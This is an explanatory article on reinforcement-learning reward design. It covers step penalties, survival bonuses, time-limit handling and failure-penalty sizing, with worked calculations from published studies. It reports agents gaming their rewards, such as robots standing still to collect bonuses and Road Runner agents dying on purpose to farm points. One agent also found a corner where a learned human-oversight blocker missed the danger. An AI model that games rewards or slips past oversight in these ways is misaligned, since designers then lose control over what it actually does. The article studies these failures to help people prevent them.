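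If the catch is uncertain, the answer also depends on what the wolf does after a failed chase. Let p be the probability that a chase of t seconds ends in a catch. If the wolf runs into the rock whenever a chase fails, hunting is better when

p × (10 − 0.1t) + (1 − p) × (−0.1t − 1.2) > −1.2

which simplifies to p > t/112. A wolf that doesn't know when to give up needs better odds. The newsletter doesn't give a time limit, so suppose that the game stops after two minutes. A wolf that chases without success until then has a return of −12.

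| Length of a successful chase | Chance needed if the wolf gives up after a failed chase | Chance needed if it keeps chasing for two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9% | 51% |
| 30 seconds | 27% | 57% |
| 60 seconds | 54% | 68% |
| 100 seconds | 89% | 90% |

A beginner wolf that catches a sheep one time in five, after 60 seconds, and otherwise runs out of time has an expected return from hunting of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × (−12) = −8.8, far worse than choosing the rock. Under the same rewards, a skilled wolf that succeeds nine times in ten, after 20 seconds, can expect 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−12) = 6, so hunting is its better choice.

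This fits the reply from one of the game's designers, who goes by Sdust. Many readers had blamed the reward, but Sdust said the main problem was too little training, and the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep. If so, hunting was probably the optimal policy all along. Heading straight for the rock was the best the half-trained wolf could do with its poor hunting skills, but it gave the wolf little practice at hunting. The occasional random moves that most training methods include can still get the wolf out of this habit, but this may take a long time.

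The designer's reply doesn't rule out the reward as part of the problem, however. A larger penalty for hitting the rock would have made it less attractive to a beginner without changing what a skilled wolf should do. Two reward functions can have the same optimal policy and still differ in how easily a learner gets stuck before reaching it.

### Telling a bad reward from unfinished training

It was unclear from the wolf's behaviour alone whether the reward or the training was at fault. Jueng's grid is small enough to calculate the optimal policy exactly and compare it with what the agent learned. Its pits end the episode, normally with a reward of −10. When Jueng changed that reward to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. The goal was still the better choice, with a discounted return of 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. But the pit was four steps from the start and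 the goal was eight, so the agent kept ending its episodes before it could discover the goal.

With the pit at +20, the agent again chose the pit in all ten runs, and this time the pit was the optimal choice. The optimal policy switches from the goal to the pit at a pit reward of 7.774. Without discounting, it would switch at 9.6, because ending in the pit saves only four step penalties of 0.1 each. Most of the advantage of the nearer ending therefore comes from discounting. Jueng admits first misreading the +5 case as a faulty reward.

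Exact calculation is impossible in most larger tasks, but a lower bound is often enough. If a simple hand-written hunter earns more reward than the rock does, the rock can't be optimal. Irpan's anecdote doesn't include that check, so it could describe either kind of problem. He thinks bad exploration leads agents to settle for poor solutions much more often than agents find clever ways to exploit a reward.

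A recent robotics project seems to have run into the same problem. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars, with a penalty of 0.05 per step and another for its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode, and an agent with no extra penalty for going near the pillars ended up colliding in every episode. When Hao instead let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty of 0.2 per step, the same kind of agent reached the goal without a collision 92.5 per cent of the time.

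Hao did not test why the early runs failed, but the per-step penalty is a plausible cause. Over a full episode of 100 steps, it adds up to 5, which is 25 times the later penalty for a step inside a pillar. An arm that can't yet reach the goal would lose much less reward by crashing at once.

### When a step penalty is safe

A step penalty is safest when only success stops it. When an agent fails, the designer can often arrange this by penalising the reset, returning the agent to a starting position and letting the episode continue, as Vasan and colleagues did when an agent ran out of time.

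If failure has to end the episode, it must cost more than the steps it saves. Let c be the charge per step, G the goal reward and F the failure penalty. Without discounting, succeeding after T steps is better than failing after f steps when

G + F > c × (T − f)

During training, T should be the time the agent currently needs, which may be many times the optimal time. If a beginner wolf takes 300 seconds on average to catch a sheep, hunting returns −20, and the penalty for hitting the rock would have to be nearly 20, instead of 1, to make that worse than hunting. A survival bonus also makes early failure less attractive, but it can make delay attractive.

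The goal must also stay reachable. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) deals with tasks in which the agent can reach states with no route to the goal. If the step penalties continue there forever without discounting, any policy that might get stuck has an infinite expected total penalty. When every policy might get stuck, these totals are all infinite and can't be used to rank the policies. The paper's remedy is a finite penalty D for getting stuck, after which the process stops. The agent then gives up wherever it expects the penalties for reaching the goal to total D or more, so D has to exceed the largest expected total that is still worth accepting to reach the goal.

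A step penalty should apply to every step, including those on which the agent does nothing useful. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes agents that had to find their way along a hidden path and received a small penalty only when they stepped off it. A perfect agent would never step off the path, so the penalty did not change the optimal policy. But the trained agents stayed on squares they knew to be safe until time ran out after 128 steps, and their success rate was zero. *RLVP* (2026) warns that agents can become inactive in the same way when every attempt fails and they have only penalties to learn from.

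Finally, charging for every step pushes the agent towards the fastest route, which may leave out other things the designer wants, such as a safe distance from obstacles. In Hao's final experiments, the arm could not observe the pillars, and without a penalty for going near them it learned to pass within about 10 millimetres. This worked for the pillars used in training, which had a radius of 3 centimetres. When Hao widened the radius to 5.5 centimetres, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision fell to 9.5 per cent. A penalty for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar widened the gap to about 48 millimetres and kept that share at 89.4 per cent, but made the path about 19 per cent longer.

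## What happens when an agent is paid for every step it survives?

A simulated robot learning to walk has the same incentive to end the episode early as the wolf that ran into a rock. Its reward usually includes penalties for effort, hard landings or straying from a target movement, and early in training it moves forward too little to offset them. If a fall ends the episode, the robot can avoid further penalties by falling, so designers often add a survival bonus for each step it stays upright.

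An early explanation appears in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), which trained two-legged and four-legged robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Every hundredth of a second, the two-legged robot received

reward = forward speed − 0.00001 × effort² − 0.00001 × impact force² + 0.2

The episode ended if the robot's centre of mass dropped below 0.8 metres. The four-legged robot had a bonus of 0.05 and a height limit of 0.2 metres. Without the bonus, according to the paper, the squared penalties might lead to a policy that ends episodes as quickly as possible. A third task, getting up from the ground, had only penalties, but the height limit didn't apply, so the robot couldn't escape them by staying down.

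Suppose an agent early in training earns 0.1 per step for moving at 0.1 metres per second and incurs penalties of 0.25 per step. Without the survival bonus, its net reward is −0.15 per step, so its total return is −3 if it falls after 20 steps and −150 if it stays up for 1,000. With a bonus of 0.2 per step, its net reward is +0.05 per step, and the returns become 1 and 50.

The designer could instead let the episode continue after a fall, but that has drawbacks. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained simulated characters to copy example movements, points out that early training data would then consist mostly of characters struggling on the ground, and the neural network would use much of its capacity to model those hopeless states. A robot may also find a way to move without getting up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a simulated walker, trained without a height limit, that fell over immediately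 and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air.

The bonus matters most at the start of training, when the other rewards are lowest, which is the reason *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) gives for its survival reward. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) adds 0.2 per step to a reward for matching a target speed, and states that this discourages early termination without shaping behaviour. That is true among policies that stay up equally long, but the bonus favours a slow, safe gait over a fast, risky one. The paper uses no bonus when the simulated rat only has to stand. The standing reward depends on how closely the rat's joints match a set pose and is always above zero, so falling already means losing reward.

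### How termination changes what training finds

Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, mapped the space a training algorithm searches. Each point on the map is one setting of the policy, and its height is that policy's total cost. Training moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a false optimum, a hollow that isn't the lowest point.

The main example Hämäläinen and colleagues used was a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The penalty for each step was the square of the pendulum's angle from vertical plus the square of the motor's torque. The policy had a single parameter, θ, and set the torque to θ times the angle. A negative θ pushes the pendulum back towards upright, and the best value was about −0.1. A θ near zero was a false optimum, where the motor does nothing and the pendulum hangs down. They compare this to a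 simulated person who rests on the ground because the penalty for effort is too large.

They then ended the episode whenever the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees. With costs, this created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum over to stop the costs. Adding a survival bonus removed the false optima. So did replacing each cost with a reward that is always positive:

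reward = e^(−angle²) + e^(−torque²)

Termination still matters with this second reward. An upright pendulum with no torque earns the maximum of 2 per step. Without termination, a pendulum that hangs down with no torque earns about half that, because it gets almost nothing for its angle but 1 for using no torque.

Hämäläinen and colleagues call early termination a "double-edged sword" because it makes training easier when all rewards are positive, but can do harm when a reward mixes positive and negative terms that aren't well balanced. They felt that earlier papers hadn't stressed this danger enough. They suggest combining termination with rewards that can't go below zero as a default, so that the designer doesn't have to tune a bonus. In their pendulum tests, however, progress was slower with positive rewards than with costs.

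The pendulum results are easy to trust within their scope, because a policy with one parameter can be mapped completely. Hämäläinen and colleagues also tested a simulated humanoid with 16 joints, ending the episode when anything but its feet touched the ground. Termination again removed false optima, but they could map only flat slices through a space of millions of parameters. The comparison between costs and rewards comes from the pendulum.

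### Learning to stand still

A survival bonus can also make standing still too rewarding. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, found this problem in the standard MuJoCo walking tasks in OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium. Four of the tasks, Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, gave a bonus on every step until the robot fell. Humanoid's bonus was 5 per step, so a robot that stood still for a full 1,000-step episode received 5,000, minus a small penalty for the effort of staying upright. It could get a little more by falling forward at the end.

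Their method makes small random changes to the weights of a simple policy, runs one episode with each change and another with its opposite, and moves the weights towards whichever did better. With the survival bonus, it found policies that kept the robot standing still for a thousand steps. A robot has to try many gaits that end in a fall before it finds one that works, and falling early meant losing most of the bonus.

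Mania and colleagues suspect that the designers of the tasks included the bonus to help methods that add random noise to every action. The noise keeps a robot moving whatever its policy outputs, so it can't easily settle into standing still. Their own policies had no such noise, so they subtracted the bonus during training. They restored it when scoring the finished policies to keep the scores comparable with other people's.

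The table gives the average number of training episodes needed to reach a set score on the four tasks. The natural gradient figures are for the better of two policy types. TRPO was a popular method that trains neural networks.

| Task | Score to reach | Random search, bonus removed | Natural gradient | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,120 | 1,973 | 8,640 | 10,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,390 | 24,000 | 25,680 | 14,250 |
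| Ant | 3,580 | 20,800 | 30,000 | 73,500 |
| Humanoid | 6,000 | 142,600 | about 130,000 | unknown |

The best humanoid policies averaged more than 11,500, the highest score reported at the time. The robots could therefore learn to walk without the bonus, but the figures compare whole methods, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing it. The results also varied with the random numbers used in training. Across 100 runs per task, the method succeeded about 70 per cent of the time on most tasks but only 20 per cent on Walker2d. Some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

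The bonus also distorted how researchers measured success. Earlier papers had counted Humanoid as solved at a score of 2,500 or 5,280. A robot can score 2,500 by standing for half an episode, and 5,280 is only 280 more than it gets for standing throughout, so Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

### How well a walker must do to beat standing

The current version of the task still has the bonus of 5. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page in the Gymnasium documentation, the robot receives it as long as its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground, and the episode terminates when the torso leaves that range. The robot also receives 1.25 times its forward speed in metres per second, minus penalties for effort and contact forces. Episodes are truncated after 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds of simulated time.

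The effort penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared actions. There are 17 actions, each at most 0.4 in magnitude, so the penalty is at most 0.1 × 17 × 0.16 = 0.272 per step. Ignoring contact forces, standing still for 1,000 steps earns between 4,728 and 5,000. The survival bonus is about 18 times the largest possible effort penalty. Moving forward at 0.22 metres per second would offset that penalty without a bonus, which helps to explain why Mania and colleagues could do without one.

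A robot that walks and then falls must stay up for a long time before falling to earn as much total reward as one that stands still. The next table excludes effort and contact penalties.

| Walking speed | Reward per step | Steps needed to match standing, no discounting | Steps needed, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 5.625 | 889 | 219 |
| 1 m/s | 6.25 | 800 | 160 |
| 2 m/s | 7.5 | 667 | 109 |
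| 4 m/s | 10 | 500 | 69 |

Early in training, an agent that walks at 1 metre per second and falls after 10 seconds gets less total reward than one that stands still. Discounting reduces this problem, but Mania and colleagues' random search compared undiscounted totals.

The Gymnasium documentation also describes a bug in earlier versions, which gave the bonus on every step even if the robot was no longer upright. With the default settings, a fall ended the episode, so the bug added only one bonus of 5 per episode. If the episode had continued after a fall, the robot could have collected 5 per step for lying on the ground.

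### Survival bonuses on recent humanoid robots

Researchers still use large survival bonuses to train policies for real robots. In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for two versions of Boston Dynamics' Atlas and for the Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid. The robots follow a joystick and walk in a recognisably human way. The reward includes 30 for every step survived and at most 10 for following the joystick, half for speed and half for turning.

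The reason for such a large bonus is clearest in the first stage of training, in which the robot copies recorded human movements. For each quantity it has to match, such as the speed or tilt of its torso, it receives a weighted reward of

5e^(−d/10) − d²

where d is the size of the error, measured in standard deviations of that quantity over the recorded movement. A perfect match earns 5. The reward reaches zero at an error of about 2 and has no lower limit beyond that. On Atlas, the weights add up to 5.5, so an error of 3 on every quantity gives a total of about −29. The bonus of 30 just covers it. Zhang and colleagues describe its purpose as discouraging premature termination and keeping the total reward positive.

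In the later stage, where the robot follows the joystick, it still gets the same bonus and so gains little by walking. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still receives the bonus of 30, the full 5 for not turning and about 0.1 for its speed. The table compares this with the two earlier rewards, again ignoring penalties.

| Reward | Standing still | Walking at 1 m/s | Standing as a share of walking |
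|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, 2015 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| Gymnasium Humanoid | 5 | 6.25 | 80% |
| HuMBLE, joystick stage | 35.1 | 40 | 88% |

Without discounting, the last column also gives the share of an episode that a walker must stay up to earn as much as a robot that stands throughout. By this measure, the HuMBLE robots had the strongest incentive to stand still, yet they learned to walk and even to sprint. This is probably because they never had to discover walking by trial and error with this reward. They entered the joystick stage with a policy that could already walk, and each attempt began in the middle of a recorded movement close to the one commanded. A robot that can walk without falling gets the same bonus whether it walks or stands, so which one earns more depends on the rest of the reward.

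Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison policy from scratch, without human movements. This policy received a survival bonus too, but they adjusted the bonus to suit the other rewards and widened the range of commanded speeds only as the robot got better at following them.

### When a time limit looks like a fall

In experiments by Pardo and colleagues, a one-legged robot called Hopper also learned to stand still and collect the survival bonus, partly for a different reason. They trained it using PPO, a common method for training neural-network policies, with no discounting and a limit of 300 steps. PPO treated the time limit as a termination, and the robot couldn't observe how much time was left.

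As in the earlier example of the robot stopped one tile short of the door, the algorithm should count future rewards after a truncation but not after a termination. The correct target y, towards which it moves its estimate for a state, is therefore:

y = r, if the episode terminated

y = r + γ × v(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and v(s′) is its estimated value. Suppose a humanoid walks steadily at 1 metre per second and earns a reward of 6.25 per step, with γ = 0.99. If it can go on indefinitely, every state is worth 6.25/0.01 = 625. When the time limit interrupts it, the correct target is 6.25 + 0.99 × 625 = 625. If the program treats the interruption as a termination, the target is only 6.25, so the algorithm learns from that step as if the humanoid had fallen and could earn no more reward.

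The robot's posture on the last step looks much the same as on any other, so the algorithm can't keep the two targets apart and learns something like their average. If all states look alike and the limit is T steps, one target in T is wrong, and the estimate v settles where

v = 6.25 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × v

| Time limit in training | Value learned | Shortfall from 625 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 569 | 9% |
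| 300 steps | 470 | 25% |
| 200 steps | 418 | 33% |
| 50 steps | 210 | 66% |

The error grows as episodes get shorter and as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.999, the true value is 6,250, and even a limit of 1,000 steps halves the estimate. This fits what Pardo and colleagues saw across 19 control tasks, where training without knowledge of the remaining time often failed completely at γ = 1.

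The error also grows as the robot improves. An untrained robot falls long before the time limit, so all its targets are correct. Once the robot can stay up for a whole episode, some of its targets give survival a value of zero. Pardo and colleagues noticed that standard PPO often kept pace at first and then levelled off on tasks such as Walker2d and Humanoid.

When Pardo and colleagues treated the time limit as part of the task and let Hopper observe the remaining time, it learned to leap forward just before the end. That leap is a mistake if the robot should keep going indefinitely, in which case the remedy is to correct the learning target instead of showing the robot the remaining time. With this correction, Hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

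The correction also helped on other tasks. Pardo and colleagues trained a rolling ball to push a cube to a series of targets, a task with no natural end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, but in tests of 1,000 steps the corrected version reached far more targets than the uncorrected one. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements, especially for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more easily than other robots.

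When rewards are negative, the same mistake makes bad states look too good. Suppose an agent receives −1 per step without discounting and is 50 steps from its goal. The correct value is −50, but if time runs out on the next step and the program treats this as termination, the target is −1. Pardo and colleagues trained agents from a stored buffer of past experience on a grid task with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Earlier researchers had found that a larger buffer made learning much worse. After Pardo and colleagues corrected the targets, agents learned much faster and buffer size hardly mattered.

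In code, the correct and faulty versions can differ by a single word. The faulty version on the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* page multiplies the next state's value by (1 − done), where "done" is 1 when an episode ends for any reason. The correct version uses (1 − terminated). In July 2022, the foundation checked the first four tutorials in a Google search for DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, and found that only one handled the two endings correctly.

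Gym's developers then replaced the single signal with two. They rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have kept ignoring the difference without warning. But gxm's *The Sharp Bits*, the documentation of a newer library, warns that most environment libraries built on JAX, a popular framework for fast numerical computing, don't account for the distinction.

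## How large should the penalty for failure be?

Like a survival bonus, any reward that an agent could still earn gives it a reason to avoid failure, even without a failure penalty. MiniHack, a library of training tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, relies on this in the default settings described on its *Reward Function* page. The agent receives 1 for reaching a staircase, 0 for dying or giving up, and −0.01 for any step on which the game clock doesn't advance, such as when it walks into a wall.

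Without discounting, and ignoring the small penalty, the agent's expected return is its probability of success. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of reaching the staircase therefore has a value of 0.7, which dying reduces to zero. If it has no chance of reaching the staircase, dying makes no difference to its return. The best policy takes a risk whenever doing so makes success more likely. Suppose the agent can run past a monster that kills it four times in ten, or take a detour on which it runs out of time five times in ten. It should run past the monster, because dying and running out of time both give 0 and the agent is less likely to fail that way. A designer who considers death worse than running out of time needs to add a penalty for dying.

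If failure doesn't end the episode, later rewards can encourage the agent to fail. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to die on purpose in the Atari game Road Runner, in which a bird scores points by eating birdseed while a coyote chases it. Dying at a precise moment on level 1 lets the agent repeat part of that level, where it earns more points than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. A penalty for dying removes this incentive only if it is larger than the extra points the agent gets by repeating level 1 instead of moving on. If repeating level 1 were worth 1,000 points and moving on were worth 200, a penalty of 700 would still leave dying the better choice.

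### How likely must success be?

Suppose success gives a reward of W, failure gives a penalty of L, and not trying is worth d. An attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected return of pW − (1 − p)L. This is more than d when

p > (L + d)/(W + L)

With W = 10 and d = 0, the chance of success needed to justify an attempt rises quickly at first as the penalty grows, then levels off towards 100%.

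| Failure penalty L | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance above zero |
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 90% |
| 990 | 99% |

The value of not trying, d, also matters. A survival bonus raises it and a step penalty lowers it. With L = 10, the agent needs a 75 per cent chance of success to make trying worthwhile if d is 5, but only 25 per cent if d is −5.

An agent can attempt most tasks in more than one way. Suppose W is 10, and the agent can take a shortcut that succeeds 90 per cent of the time or a safe route that succeeds 99 per cent of the time but incurs 3 more in step penalties. It can also stay put and receive 0. The expected returns are 9 − 0.1L for the shortcut and 6.9 − 0.01L for the safe route.

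| Failure penalty L | Shortcut | Safe route | Staying put | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6.9 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 8 | 6.8 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 50 | 4 | 6.4 | 0 | Safe route |
| 500 | −41 | 1.9 | 0 | Safe route |
| 1,000 | −91 | −3.1 | 0 | Staying put |

The safe route is best for penalties between about 23 and 690. With a smaller penalty the agent takes the risky shortcut, and with a larger one it doesn't move. The lower limit is the reward the agent gives up by taking the safe route (2.1) divided by the reduction in its chance of failure (0.09).

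This range is wide, but it applies to an agent that has already learned both routes. Suppose a beginner succeeds 50 per cent of the time on the shortcut and 70 per cent on the safe route. Its returns are 5 − 0.5L and 4 − 0.3L, so staying put is its best option once L exceeds about 13. The skilled agent prefers the safe route only when L is above 23, so no fixed penalty suits both. A beginner that stays put also gets no practice, much as the AI wolf got little practice at hunting. In games, the same preference for staying put can lead an agent to stall.

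The designer can start with a small penalty for failure and raise it as the agent improves, or penalise waiting. If running out of time gives −20, the beginner keeps trying until L reaches 80, and the skilled agent until L reaches 2,690. The lower limit of 23 doesn't change, because it depends only on how the two routes compare.

### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting shrinks the reward for success and the penalty for failure equally when they would arrive at the same time. It matters more when a risky action gives a reward now and leads to failure later. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 200 steps away is discounted to 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of its full size.

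Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 reward by skipping a recharge, but its battery is then certain to run out later. The table gives the penalty needed to cancel that gain.

| Delay before failure | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 29 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 steps | about 376,000 | 27 | 11 |
| 200 steps | about 14 billion | 75 | 12 |

A large penalty may therefore have almost no effect on the decision that caused the failure. The designer can raise γ or the penalty, but penalising an earlier event is often simpler, such as letting the battery fall below the level needed to get back to the charger.

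### A penalty large enough to rule failure out

Some failures are so serious that the designer wants the agent to avoid them whenever it can, however much reward it gives up. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved that a finite penalty can achieve this. They divide states into those from which the agent can avoid failure forever and those from which failure is inevitable, as when a robot has driven off a shelf but not yet hit the floor.

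The proof compares doomed states with safe ones. A doomed agent can't escape the penalty, so increasing the penalty lowers the value of every doomed state without limit. An agent in a safe state can always avoid the penalty, so the value of that state never falls below what the best failure-free policy earns. Once the penalty is large enough, every action that leads to a doomed state is worse than every action that keeps the agent safe. An optimal policy then never fails from a safe state and earns as much reward as any policy that never fails. Increasing the penalty further doesn't change what an optimal policy does from safe states.

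Let k be the longest time for which a doomed agent can put off failure, A the most discounted reward it can collect in that time, and V the lowest value of any safe state. Apart from a correction for the reward on the step that leaves the safe states, a penalty L is sufficient when

L > (A − V)/γᵏ

The sufficient penalty therefore grows exponentially with the delay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a simpler bound that needs only the range of rewards. If the agent receives −P on every step after failing, and failure follows an unsafe action within H steps, it is enough that

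P > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty P at each step after failure must exceed 0.11 if failure follows within 10 steps, and 6.5 if it may take 200. These are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 646 at the moment of failure. The highest possible return is 100, so the larger penalty is more than six times that.

In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf receives −1 per second until it reaches the far end, where it receives 0. It receives +1 per second while falling off the near edge. Suppose crossing takes five seconds and discounting shrinks rewards by a factor of about 2.7 each second. By their formula, to make falling worse than crossing, the penalty for hitting the floor must exceed 4.4 if the fall lasts one second, 13.7 if it lasts two, and 295 if it lasts five.

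Discounting less helps only up to a point. If rewards shrink by the same factor every 0.2 seconds, the penalty for a one-second fall must be 59. If they shrink by that factor every ten seconds, the penalty must be 5.4, slightly more than the original 4.4, because the robot now gives more weight to the negative rewards on the shelf.

Massiani and colleagues also calculated sufficient penalties for a simplified satellite that has to settle at a target height. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range.

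| Reward for the task | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 when at rest at the target height, 0 elsewhere | Any penalty above 0 |
| 1 when near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 when moving fast, plus a penalty for using the thruster | 136 |

The second reward needs a large penalty because the satellite receives it even when passing the target height too fast to avoid failure. The third gives negative rewards in safe states, which gives the satellite an incentive to fail early. The required penalties are also large because γ was only 0.6, so a penalty ten steps away counts for only 0.6 per cent of its size. The first reward didn't strictly need a penalty, since the satellite could reach the target from every safe state and had to avoid failure to do so.

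The theorem assumes that actions have predictable results, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a limit on how long an agent can delay failure once it can no longer avoid it. The theorem concerns exact optimal policies, and Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only approximates the values. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, because very large penalties can hinder exploration and make the calculations unstable.

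Algorithms such as Soft Actor-Critic also reward the agent for varying its actions, so it always has some chance of taking a dangerous one. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the theorem to this case. A finite penalty can then make the policy as close to safe as the designer likes, but not perfectly safe.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

In many tasks, chance makes some failures unavoidable. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of failure as small as possible. They looked for the smallest penalty that makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the other rewards are. Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

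- **Diameter (D):** the largest expected number of steps before the episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end it.
- **Controllability (C):** how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. They find the largest difference that each pair of policies makes in any state, and take the smallest of these.

If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, their penalty is

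(R_max − R_min) × D/C

or −R_min if that is larger. The reasoning resembles the calculation for the shortcut. Over D steps, one policy can earn at most (R_max − R_min) × D more than another, so this is the most that the agent could gain by accepting a higher risk. Dividing by C makes the penalty large enough to outweigh that gain even when the safer policy reduces the risk only slightly.

Their example is a chain of four states in which each move gives −1. The goal is two moves away and an unsafe state is one move away. Without randomness, ending in the unsafe state returns −1 and reaching the goal returns −2, so failing gives the higher return. D = 2, C = 1 and the rewards range from −1 to 0, so the formula gives 2. Any penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice.

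The 2023 paper presented the formula as the exact threshold. In a later poster, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) claimed only that D and C give lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty. They also proved that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no known method does this efficiently for every task.

Their practical method avoids calculating D and C. The agent tracks the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and uses the difference between them as the penalty whenever it fails. If it keeps failing by accident, its lowest estimate falls and the penalty grows. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps this rule, which has no settings to tune.

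In the 2023 experiments, an agent on a small grid had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and a random move replaced one in four of the moves it chose. It received 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 per step. Fixed penalties ranged from 0 to 5. Small ones led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the self-adjusting penalty gave a reasonable balance between safety and learning speed.

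Nangue Tasse and colleagues then trained a simulated robot to reach a target among hazards, where any collision ended the episode. They compared their self-adjusting penalty with ordinary training, which gave −1 for a collision, and with two methods designed to keep total collisions at zero. Agents trained with the other three methods learned short, risky routes and continued to collide often. The agent with the self-adjusting penalty collided far less and still learned the task, although it earned a lower return. It also took wide detours, because the method treats every unsafe ending as equally bad. An agent that should avoid hitting a child more strongly than breaking a vase would need penalties of different sizes.

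### Does avoiding failure mean finishing?

In the theory behind *ROSARL*, an agent that minimises failure also finishes whenever it can, but only because Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who use no discounting, assume that a policy that might never end its episode has an infinitely bad value. Every optimal policy must therefore reach an ending, and it can avoid an unsafe one only by reaching a safe one.

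A step penalty with no discounting and no time limit satisfies this assumption. With γ = 0.99, however, waiting forever at −0.1 per step gives a total return of only −10. Suppose a short attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of L for failure. Its expected return is 0.9 − 0.1L, which falls below −10 once L exceeds 109, so a larger penalty makes the agent wait forever. Without discounting, no finite failure penalty could do this. A time limit can have the same effect as discounting, because it also caps the total penalty for waiting.

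The theorem in *Safe Value Functions* guarantees the best policy among those that never fail, but that policy may not finish the task either. In the earlier example with the two routes, only staying put is free of risk, so a penalty above 690 makes the agent stay put. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this by setting every task reward to zero. Any failure penalty then teaches the agent which states to avoid but gives it no reason to go anywhere in particular. To make an agent finish, the designer has to add a reward for reaching the goal or a penalty for waiting.

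### Why penalised agents keep failing

A large enough penalty makes failure a bad choice for an optimal agent, but a trained agent may still fail. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari games. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. A human first blocked every forbidden action for four and a half hours. One group of agents then played without blocking but received a large negative reward for each failure.

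This penalty exceeded the highest return an agent could earn in an episode by 46 points in Pong and 15,000 points in Road Runner. Failures became much rarer but never stopped. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so Saunders and colleagues couldn't set a large penalty.

The researchers traced the remaining failures in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. To check this, they counted how often a trained agent attempted a forbidden action while something else blocked that action.

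| Agent's behaviour | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions with some randomness | 0.012 attempts per episode | 0.003 |
| Always takes the action it rates highest | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became much rarer only when learning stopped. During training, the agent's probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, even after it had mastered the game. An agent that rarely fails rarely receives the penalty, so a larger penalty may not solve the problem. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) describe a related difficulty in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer examples of failure, which makes it harder to estimate which states are still safe.

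Saunders and colleagues instead trained a second network to imitate the human and keep blocking dangerous actions indefinitely. This eliminated failures in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, an early version worked until about 16 million frames into training, when the agent found a new way to benefit from dying. It moved to the top right corner of the screen, where the second network apparently failed to detect the danger, and waited for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, and the retrained network cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight.

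### Limiting the failure rate instead

A designer who can accept a certain failure rate can state it directly. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises its return while keeping a separate total, such as the expected number of failures, below a limit. The usual way to train such an agent is to use a penalty that adjusts itself, known as a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. After each round of training, the program updates it:

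λ ← λ + step size × (failure rate − limit), but never below 0

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) describes λ as a learned penalty for breaking the limit. The penalty rises while the agent fails too often and falls once the agent is safer than the limit requires.

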